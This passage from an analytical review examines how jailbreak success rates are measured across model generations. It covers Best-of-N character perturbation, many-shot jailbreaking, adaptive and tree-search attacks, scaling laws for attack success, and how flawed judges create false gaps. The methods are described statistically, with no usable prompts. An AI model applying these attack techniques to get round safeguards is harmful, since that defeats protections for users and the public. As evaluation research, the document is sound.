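Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker explains only part of the gap. A stronger attacker should help about equally with both attacks, but the gap is far larger under persuasion. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make a model look safer, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

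The assumption about equal help is doubtful because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its single prompt, while tree search can make up for a weak first prompt with later ones. A better writer might therefore gain much more under persuasion, which would match the pattern in the data. Franco also argues from a conditional tree-search gap of exactly zero, but the study's own rates are 9.7% and 12.1%. The drop on child safety is good evidence that Fable 5.1 improved in that category, but it doesn't rule out help from the attacker in other categories. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco acknowledges that nobody has done this.

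The scoring model also changed, which affects only tree search. This model flags possible successes during an attack, and only flagged responses reach the five judges. Qwen3.7 Max was the scorer for the first two models, and the attacker model itself was the scorer for Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 60% of the flagged responses from Fable 5 and 94% of those from Fable 5.1. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest successes and missed others. If so, Fable 5.1's true rate under tree search is higher than 8.75%, and the gap shrinks less than it appears to.

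The strictness of the judges matters less for this pair. With the two attacks pooled, Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate whether one vote or all five are required to count a success. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but a lower rate when three or more are required.

The direction of the gaps also varies by category. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help with 15.7% of criminal and economic requests, up from 0.5% for Fable 5, but under tree search its rate for child-safety requests was about half Fable 5's. A request set with more child-safety items would have shown a smaller overall regression. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help with 11.4% of cybersecurity requests, while both Fable models stayed near 1%. One would expect Anthropic's cyber safeguards to have the most effect in this category.

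### What developers report

The system cards that developers publish with new models include scores on harmful requests. They provide the longest series of results on direct or nearly direct requests, but models score close to the maximum on the simplest tests.

Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports how often models responded harmlessly to single requests that violate the company's policies. The rate rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so the failure rate fell from 2.7% to 1.2%, a factor of 2.2. The margins of error are 0.43 and 0.29 points, so the 1.5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But letting Opus 4 reason at length before answering raised its score by 0.8 points, about half the gap between the two releases.

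Because scores were already so close to the maximum, Anthropic later added harder tests. Its card for Opus 4.6 includes a separate experimental set of more difficult requests, both harmful and harmless. In recent cards, Anthropic reports little change between releases. It found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on single harmful requests and broadly in line with it over several turns of conversation. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 across its safeguards tests.

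OpenAI's models reached the ceiling at about the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its standard set of disallowed requests had become relatively saturated, and the company planned to stop publishing it. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations modelled on real use and built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. Many of the conversations have several turns, so the scores are not strictly direct-request scores. They do measure the model alone, because OpenAI runs the test without its filters.

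The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), shows the share of responses that OpenAI's grader did not mark as unsafe. The first four models are the "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Violent wrongdoing | Non-violent wrongdoing | Extremism | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 83.1% |
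| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 98.7% | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 70.8% |

Scores do not improve steadily in any of these categories. On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest score of the five. OpenAI considers the GPT-5.6 models similar to their predecessors except on gore.

Some of these categories seem to contain very few conversations. Every extremism score in the table is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests a set of 53. If so, the fall from 100% to 92.5% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is a difference of four conversations, and the Wilson intervals for the two scores overlap (about 93% to 100% and 82% to 97%).

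#### When the measurement moves

A model's score can change between system cards by more than the gap between generations. On violent wrongdoing, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 93.4% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's later card *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates, gives 90.1% and 91.3% for the same two models. Both scores fell by more than 2 points, while the gap between the models is about 1 point in either card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should compare scores only within one table.

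Even a single table can mix scores from different test sets. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported a hate score of 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and found that requests to translate hateful text had lowered it, although its policies allow such translation. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment sets, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the combined set. But the card's hate scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to their scores on the old hate set, so the apparent rise from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 100% for GPT-5.5 may come from the new set.

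OpenAI also updates models without giving them a new number. Between its release and its May update, GPT-5.5 Instant rose from 91.3% to 95.9% on violent wrongdoing and from 83.6% to 98.9% on sexual content. Both changes are larger than the differences between GPT-5.3 Instant and the original GPT-5.5 Instant in the same categories. A comparison of generations therefore needs the date of each version as well as its name.

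#### Developers' tests under attack

The GPT-5 card includes a static test in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. On non-violent crime, the share of safe responses rose from 98.5% for o3 to 99.5% for the thinking version of GPT-5. The failure rate fell by two thirds, which sounds large, but the difference is only 1 percentage point. The faster version of GPT-5 scored 93.4%, slightly below the 93.7% of its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI treats both pairs as roughly level, which is reasonable given such small differences.

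For more recent models, OpenAI uses adaptive attackers that work over several turns. It reports the share of cases in which the model avoids unsafe help on all n attempts, which is 1 − ASR(n) in the notation used earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to GPT-5.5 on this test. The two also score similarly on most of the difficult conversations, so the gap between them is small with or without an adaptive attacker. OpenAI calls the adaptive-attack results directional because it is still changing the test and because a large number of attempts tests the grader as well as the model.

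GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an exception to this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the difficult conversations, and as significantly more robust to jailbreaks. The newer model's advantage seems clearer against jailbreaks than on ordinary harmful requests, though the two tests use different scales and grading rules.

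Astra's advantage over earlier models on OpenAI's static jailbreak test comes partly from how the test was made. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to do badly on them. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The adaptive test is better evidence because it searches for each model's weaknesses afresh. According to OpenAI, the adaptive test's attackers were also quite different from those used to train Astra, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

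## Why can a gap shrink under adaptive attack?

Two model generations can score far apart on direct requests and close together under attack, even if both tests are sound. Attackers usually get more than one try, some requests are harder to get answered than others, and a prompt can include examples that make compliance more likely. Simple arithmetic shows that each of these can close the gap, but also that the gap can widen first, so the result depends on how far the attacker goes.

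### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a model gives harmful help with a request with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The attacker fails only if every try fails, so the chance of at least one success in K tries is

ASR(K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Take an older generation with p = 20% on every request and a newer one with p = 2%.

| Tries | Older generation | Newer generation | Difference | Ratio |
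|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 10 |
| 12 | 93.1% | 21.5% | 71.6 points | 4.3 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 33.2% | 65.6 points | 3.0 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 points | 1.2 |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98.2% | 1.8 points | 1.02 |

The difference grows to four times its original size before it closes, while the ratio falls from the start. A tester who allows 12 tries would report that the attack widened the gap, and one who allows 200 would report that the gap nearly vanished.

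The difference peaks later when both generations are safer. With p at 1% and 0.1%, it peaks at about 255 tries. At 25 tries, the success rates are 22.2% and 2.5%, so a gap of 0.9 points on direct requests grows to almost 20 points. This effect may partly explain why the gap between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 grew under attack.

In the table's example, an attacker needs 14 tries against the older generation and 149 against the newer one to have a 95% chance of success. The newer generation takes about 11 times as many tries for any target success rate, even though both success rates approach 100% as the attacker keeps trying.

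An attacker who learns from refusals can raise p from one try to the next, so the rates should converge sooner than the formula predicts. But repeated tries don't always help. Under greedy decoding, for example, sending the same prompt 200 times adds nothing to sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that K tries are different only if the attacker varies the prompt at random or if the model or its defences respond at random. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the tries differed.

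### Ten thousand tries at each request

The best-known data on repeated attempts come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024). The researchers sent 159 HarmBench requests to eight models and systems up to 10,000 times each, making small random changes to the characters every time. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would flag at least one response to almost every request, so the researchers checked the flagged responses by hand.

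| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 0.6% | 0% |
| 100 altered tries | 41% | About 11–15% |
| 10,000 altered tries | 78% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct result was one request out of 159, so the direct test could not distinguish it from Gemini. After 100 tries, the two models were between 26 and 30 points apart. The range for Gemini comes from the reported share of its successes that came within the first 100 tries. These models come from different developers, but two generations of one family could diverge in the same way.

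At 500 tries, the random changes produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending the plain request did, for the strongest model from each of three developers. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, the prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Much of the method's success therefore came from chance, as the formula assumes.

The formula fits badly in another respect. If every request had the same p, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would imply a p of about 0.5%, and nearly every request would succeed within 1,000 tries. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still at 78% after 10,000 tries, and the gap between the two models was still 28 points when it should have closed long before, so some requests must be much harder to get answered than others.

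### Variation between requests

When p differs from request to request, the success rate is an average over the whole prompt set:

ASR(K) = 1 − (1/n) × [(1 − p₁)^K + … + (1 − pₙ)^K]

where n is the number of requests and pᵢ is the chance of success per try on request xᵢ. With one try, this is just the average of the pᵢ, so the direct score contains no information about how they vary. With more tries, the variation matters.

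One model might always answer the same 2% of requests and never the others, while another answers every request 2% of the time. Both score 2% on direct requests. After 200 tries at each request, the first model has still answered only 2% of them, while the second has answered 98.2% at least once. A tester could begin to tell them apart by sending every request twice, because the first model would answer the same requests both times and the second would almost never answer a request twice.

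If two models have the same direct score, repeated tries succeed on fewer requests against the model whose answer rate varies more from request to request. Extra tries add little on requests it readily answers or on those it almost always refuses. A newer generation can therefore do better than an older one on direct requests but worse under repeated attack. Suppose the older generation always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, while the newer one has a 1% chance of answering any request on each try. Their direct scores are 5% and 1%. After five tries per request, each has answered about 5% of requests at least once. After 100 tries, the newer generation has answered 63% and the older one still 5%.

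*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One attack makes random changes to the text, and the other, ADV-LLM, is a language model trained to write strings that make another model comply. The random changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

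The same requests tend to be hard for different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each one took, most of the rank correlations between models were 0.6 to 0.8. At large budgets, a gap between two models therefore depends mainly on a shared set of hard requests. There may be few of these in a set of 159, so a different selection of requests could change the gap considerably.

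### Power law or exponential?

Researchers disagree about how quickly adaptive attacks succeed on the last requests a model still refuses. That speed affects how far a tester can extrapolate a gap measured with a small attack budget.

For a single request, the chance that every try has failed is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially. Each further try multiplies it by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues found that the average over requests falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

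−ln ASR(K) = a × K^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − ASR(K). Under a power law, each doubling of the number of tries, rather than each additional try, then multiplies the failure rate by roughly the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can be true at once. The simplest case is a prompt set in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

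∫₀¹ (1 − p)^K dp = 1 / (K + 1)

After nine tries, 10% of requests remain unbroken. If p were 50% for every request, the direct score would be the same, but only 0.2% would remain. As the number of tries, K, grows, the easy requests drop out of the average and those with tiny p dominate it. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. A smaller b means more requests with a tiny p and slower progress for the attacker.

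Their account also explains why the success rate on Llama 3 8B, an exception in the earlier data, rose faster than any power law. Every request in the set had succeeded within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

Feng and colleagues assumed that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. This also leads to a power law, with exponent α. If an attacker has made k tries at each request, the forecast for a larger number K is

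1 − ASR(K) ≈ [1 − ASR(k)] × (k/K)^α

With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries would cut a failure rate of 30% to about 12%. (One sentence in the paper wrongly links a small α to rapid growth.) Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The comparison method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its p, was off by 12 points. It sets p to zero for any request that has not succeeded in 100 tries, although a request with a true p of 1 in 500 will usually fail on all of the first 100 tries and usually succeed at least once within 1,000.

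Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that if a strong attack raises p above some minimum on every request, the average failure rate falls exponentially rather than as a power law, because no nearly impossible requests remain. They sampled many responses to AdvBench and HarmBench requests, with and without strings from known attacks. Without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B's chance of a safe response was close to 100% on most requests. Under attack, even the safest requests had only about a 90% chance, so 50 tries would produce at least one unsafe response to any of them more than 99% of the time. For a stronger GPT model, the average failure rate still followed a power law under attack.

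Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both descriptions. The exponent in this study rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, so doubling the tries cut the failure rate by 7% early on and by 75% later. Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited size of the prompt set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the average failure rate follows that request's. When Biroli used smaller subsets of the prompts, the exponential stage began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

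Biroli's alternative assumes that −ln p, a measure of how hard a request is, follows a bell curve across requests. When it was fitted to at most 100 altered prompts per request and extended to 10,000, its predicted failure rate was off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' formula was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

The judge in those comparisons was poor. In a blind human check of responses from one of the models, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge. Biroli repeated the analysis with the HarmBench judge, and again counting only responses that both judges flagged, and the alternative still predicted best. The study covers only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of its attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text.

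Biroli's criticism of the exponential stage is convincing, because the average over any finite set of breakable requests must eventually become exponential. This effect could also explain Halder and colleagues' results, since a strong attack raises p on the hardest request and so makes the exponential stage start sooner. Repeating the test with ten times as many distinct requests would help to settle this. If the exponential stage still began at the same number of tries, Halder and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible.

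The choice of curve affects a comparison of generations most beyond the number of tries tested. Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models and that a varied considerably. Suppose b is 0.3 for both generations, and a is 3 for the older and 6 for the newer. Their success rates would be 5% and 0.2% after one try, 47% and 22% after 100, and 83% and 68% after 10,000. The gap closes far more slowly than in the example with a fixed p. If the exponent b rises with the number of tries, the gap would close sooner than this forecast suggests.

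Biroli's model also allows the ranking of two generations to reverse as the attack budget grows. If both have the same typical difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty is easier to break at small budgets and harder to break at large ones, because its easiest requests succeed at once and its hardest take much longer.

### Examples in the prompt

An attacker can also raise p by putting examples in the prompt. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, an ability known as in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and then adding the real request.

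One way to think about this is as Bayesian updating. Before any examples, the model gives a certain probability to behaving like an assistant that complies, called the prior. Each example is evidence for that behaviour and shifts the odds towards it:

odds after s examples = prior odds × L^s

where L is the factor by which one example multiplies the odds. A direct request contains no examples, so on this account it measures the prior alone. The prior says nothing about L, which determines how fast the behaviour changes once examples appear.

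Suppose each example doubles the odds, so L = 2, and the prior is 1 in 100 for the older generation and 1 in 10,000 for the newer one.

| Examples | Older generation | Newer generation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 point |
| 7 | 56% | 1.3% | 55 points |
| 10 | 91% | 9.3% | 82 points |
| 13 | 98.8% | 45% | 54 points |
| 20 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.9 points |

The older generation reaches even odds after about 7 examples and the newer one after about 13. The newer generation's prior is a hundred times smaller, but this delays even odds by fewer than seven examples. Lowering L, the factor by which each example multiplies the odds, would delay even odds much more. If L were 1.1 instead of 2, the newer generation would reach even odds only after about 97 examples.

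### What safety training changes

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used this account to study what post-training does, comparing the base Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained Instruct version. They filled prompts with as many examples of harmful behaviour as would fit, some built from HarmBench, and recorded the probability of a harmful continuation after each example. Then they fitted a curve with separate terms for the prior and for the effect of the examples.

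The Instruct version had a lower prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples, the behaviour became dominant in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that the training lowered this prior but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. If the same is true of successive generations, a newer model could refuse far more direct requests than an older one but still comply after only a few more examples.

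This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from one pair of models and measures the probability of a set continuation rather than judged harmful responses. The curve-fitting also doesn't show that language models update in a Bayesian way, because three formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well across seven instruction-tuned models. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian. In their experiments with small models trained on artificial data, a common form of preference optimisation also changed more than the prior.

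Real curves also differ from the doubling example in several ways. Some examples are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues added a term for how much a typical example counts. Many models performed worse near the end of their context window, the longest text they can process at once, and the researchers discarded the last 10% of it. The effect of each new example also tends to shrink. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that Anil and colleagues, who identified the attack, found a power law between the number of examples and the negative log-probability of the harmful response. Under a simple power law, going from 100 to 200 examples has the same proportional effect as going from one to two.

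Ackerman and Panickssery also found that training can reduce the effect of the examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate response. Earlier work had suggested that such training shifts the starting point of the curve without changing its slope. In their experiments, the slope became much flatter, and on some test sets additional examples no longer helped the attacker. With the most examples that would reliably fit, 48 on most of the sets, the original model was highly vulnerable, but the attacks almost never worked on the retrained one. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests.

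Attacks with no examples or only four mostly failed against both versions, so a direct test would have shown little difference between them, even though their results under a many-shot attack were far apart. This is again a single small model, and the researchers did not test whether the training helps against other kinds of attack. But it does show that post-training's effect on learning from examples need not be weak.

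Attackers can combine examples of compliance with repeated tries. In Hughes and colleagues' study, a prompt with 100 examples, used alone, got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 6.3% of harmful requests. Random text changes alone took about 6,000 tries to reach 74%, and adding the examples cut that to 274.

### When should a gap persist?

A gap should persist under a larger budget if the safer generation also refuses reworded versions of the requests it refuses in plain words. If some share r of requests never succeeds, whatever the attacker writes, the success rate cannot rise above 1 − r. If r is 0 for the older generation and 40% for the newer one, the rates level off at 100% and 60%, leaving a 40-point gap however long the attacker continues.

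After 10,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues had got harmful answers to 94% of requests from an ordinary Llama 8B model and 52% from a Llama 8B model with the Circuit Breakers defence. The order in which the defended model gave way to requests was also less similar to that of the other models, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, so the defence may protect in a different way. The defence held up fairly well against these random changes to the text, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated it every time.

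A lasting gap can therefore reflect the limits of one attack. Feng and colleagues' results after 1,000 tries, scored by the HarmBench judge, show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 100% |
| Random text changes | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini looks 25 points safer than Llama 3.1 under ADV-LLM attacks, but the gap disappears under attacks from Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write varied jailbreaks. The ADV-LLM version tested was trained to attack Llama 3 8B, which probably explains why it succeeded every time against the closely related Llama 3.1. To claim that a gap persists, a tester needs several different attacks, including some developed against the safer model.

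Failed tries also can't prove that a request is unbreakable, however many there are. If 10,000 independent tries at a request all fail, p, the chance that a single try succeeds, could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 10,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

A gap can also persist because the attacker runs out of tries. Price is a weak limit, at least for simple attacks. Hughes and colleagues paid only $9 to make 100 tries at each request to GPT-4o, and got it to comply with half of the requests. A many-shot attack can use only as many examples as fit in the context window. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an attack on their retrained model would start to work at about 256 examples for one set of questions, which would need a window four times as long as theirs.

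Bans can also preserve a gap, but only if they are hard to evade. Suppose each try has a 20% chance of success against the older generation and a 2% chance against the newer one. An attacker who loses access after ten tries would succeed on 89% of requests to the older generation and 18% to the newer one. With 20 accounts, the attacker would have 200 tries, and the gap would shrink to less than 2 points.

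## Can the test itself create a gap?

A gap between two generations can come entirely from how a tester scores the responses. For example, in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (November 2026), Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open-weight models and scored the responses with two judges. One searched for refusal phrases, and the other was a language model that read the content. The two judges gave sharply different results for two successive Llama releases.

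| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 16.8% | 40.8% | 24.0 points |
| Content: harmful or partly harmful | 17.2% | 18.4% | 1.2 points |
| Content: clearly harmful only | 1.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 points |

The phrase-matching judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The listed phrases used straight apostrophes ('), but Llama 3.1 8B wrote many of its refusals with curly ones (’). Computers treat these as different characters, so a search for "I can't" does not find "I can’t".

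At least 49 of the 102 successes counted against Llama 3.1 8B were refusals with curly apostrophes. Removing them leaves 53, or 21.2%, compared with 42 for Llama 3 8B. Chance could easily explain a difference of 11 responses. The judge also counted many of the models' failed attempts to decode disguised requests as successes because they were longer than 50 characters.

These totals pool 50 prompts of each of five kinds: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the model's instructions, and disguised text such as ciphers. Under the content judge, both Llama models scored 0% on direct requests. The false gap is therefore not a gap on direct requests, though with only 50 of them, each model's true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

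The content judge is also a weak standard. It was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and it judged only the first 500 characters of each response. Nobody had validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman also saw the judge's results before they decided to count partly harmful responses. The count of curly apostrophes is the best evidence that the 24-point gap is false, and it doesn't depend on the content judge.

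Phrase matching can also underestimate the success rate. On direct requests to Mistral 7B, it gave a rate of 16%, while the content judge gave 46%. Some of the responses that only the judge counted as successes may have contained a refusal phrase along with partly harmful content.

Refusals also change in style from one generation to the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. A judge that looks only for apologies would miss most of the newer refusals, making the newer models appear much less safe. A longer phrase list that included explicit statements of refusal would do better, since about 90% of refusals across the 16 models contained one.

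The change varies by developer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which used human ratings, newer GPT and Claude versions gave far fewer stock refusals than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model gave more. Models can also refuse by steering the user towards something else. *Enmo Safety* (2026) reports that a detector that read only the opening of each reply missed these refusals. In one test, the detector agreed with a model judge on 30.6% of replies.

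### How a judge's errors become a gap

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can miss harmful responses, and it can flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the observed rate is on average

observed rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

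Suppose two generations both give harmful help on 2% of direct requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from each. But the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the older generation's harmless responses and 20% of the newer one's, perhaps because the newer model refuses in an unfamiliar style.

Older generation: 2% × 90% + 98% × 1% = 2.8%

Newer generation: 2% × 90% + 98% × 20% = 21.4%

The newer generation appears almost eight times as likely to give harmful help, although the true rates are identical. False positives matter most when the true rate is low, because nearly all the responses are harmless and could be wrongly flagged. Missed harm has much less effect here, since both observed rates would fall by less than a percentage point if the judge's sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%.

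If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both generations, it can't reverse the gap unless it is worse than chance. The formula then gives

observed gap = (s − f) × true gap

For instance, if a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. The difference between the two rates, s − f, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless responses as often as harmful ones.

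A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still create a gap between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's responses are truly harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time about both, yet it flags 46% of one system's responses as harmful and 60% of the other's. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses from the first system and 90% from the second, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of the harmless ones.

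They also point to signs of the problem in published results. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion noticed that both their judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. If both judges were meant to measure the same thing, at least one of those rankings must be wrong.

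A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Rearranging the formula gives

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For the newer generation above, this gives (21.4% − 20%) / (90% − 20%), or 2%, which is the true rate. In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f from responses that people have labelled. If the judge flagged 20 of 100 responses that people had labelled harmless, the Wilson interval for f would be about 13% to 29%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 10%, which is far too wide a range for comparing two safe models.

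The correction can also make a comparison worse if the tester measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's J was about 0.38 for answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. These judges assessed correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to judges that assess harm.

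*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor automated customer transactions, argues that even a judge's reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the cases. If 5 of 50 responses are harmful and the judge has a 20% chance of catching each one, it will miss all five about a third of the time and report 0% when the true rate is 10%.

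### Asking the same question 100 times

Judging errors matter more when a tester collects many responses to each request. With 100 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would count about 63% of requests as successes even if every response were harmless.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment of this kind on Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers took 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, and sent each one unchanged 100 times. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. A request counted as a success if the judging procedure marked at least one of its 100 responses as successful.

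| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal check by a researcher | – | About 42% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text that included words from the request. The content judge, Qwen3-30B, required a response to be specific and convincing enough to score above 0.5, and its verdicts agreed well with the manual check. But that check relied on one person's subjective judgment, and nobody had formally validated Qwen3-30B for this task.

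Even the lowest figure, 42%, is far above the single-response result of 0%. Llama 2 7B Chat evidently gives some harmful help if a user asks often enough, but the phrase search greatly exaggerated this. The number of responses changed the content judge's score by 50 points, and the choice of judge changed the 100-response score by another 50. Both differences are larger than the gaps between generations reported earlier, and all the responses came from one model.

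In the same study, the judges disagreed even more on requests translated into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani. Across three models, the success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to the content judge. The researchers read 50 selected responses from one of the models, Vicuna 7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

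### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. That comparison would be meaningless even if the doctors counted the survivors accurately.

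The 0% and 50% in the repeated-request experiment fail the condition of coherence because the 0% estimates how often a single response is harmful, while the 50% estimates how often at least one of 100 is. The false Llama gap fails the condition of validity because both rates were meant to estimate the same quantity, but the judge measured one of them badly. Changing the success rule, as the Gemma study did between its two versions, changes the quantity being estimated, so rates from the two versions aren't comparable even if every verdict is correct.

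Raising the temperature can increase the chance that a harmful request succeeds at least once in many responses without changing the success rate with one response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and collected 49 responses per request for each setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature, while the success rate with one response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures.

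At low temperatures, many requests had almost no chance of success. Raising the temperature gave more of them a small chance, so they could succeed with repeated sampling. It also made other requests less likely to succeed, so the average success rate for a single response barely changed, though it rose more clearly for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Two generations tested at different default temperatures could therefore have similar success rates with one response per request and very different rates with 49.

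A test's validity also depends on its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against the OpenAI usage policy that probably applied when the prompt set was written. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not violate it. OpenAI has since revised the policy several times. If a developer relaxes a rule between two model generations, tests that use an old prompt set will count the new model's intended answers as failures.

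### What else changes between generations

Even with the same prompts and judge, testers may run two model generations under different conditions. These differences matter most when they compare a new model's score with one published years earlier.

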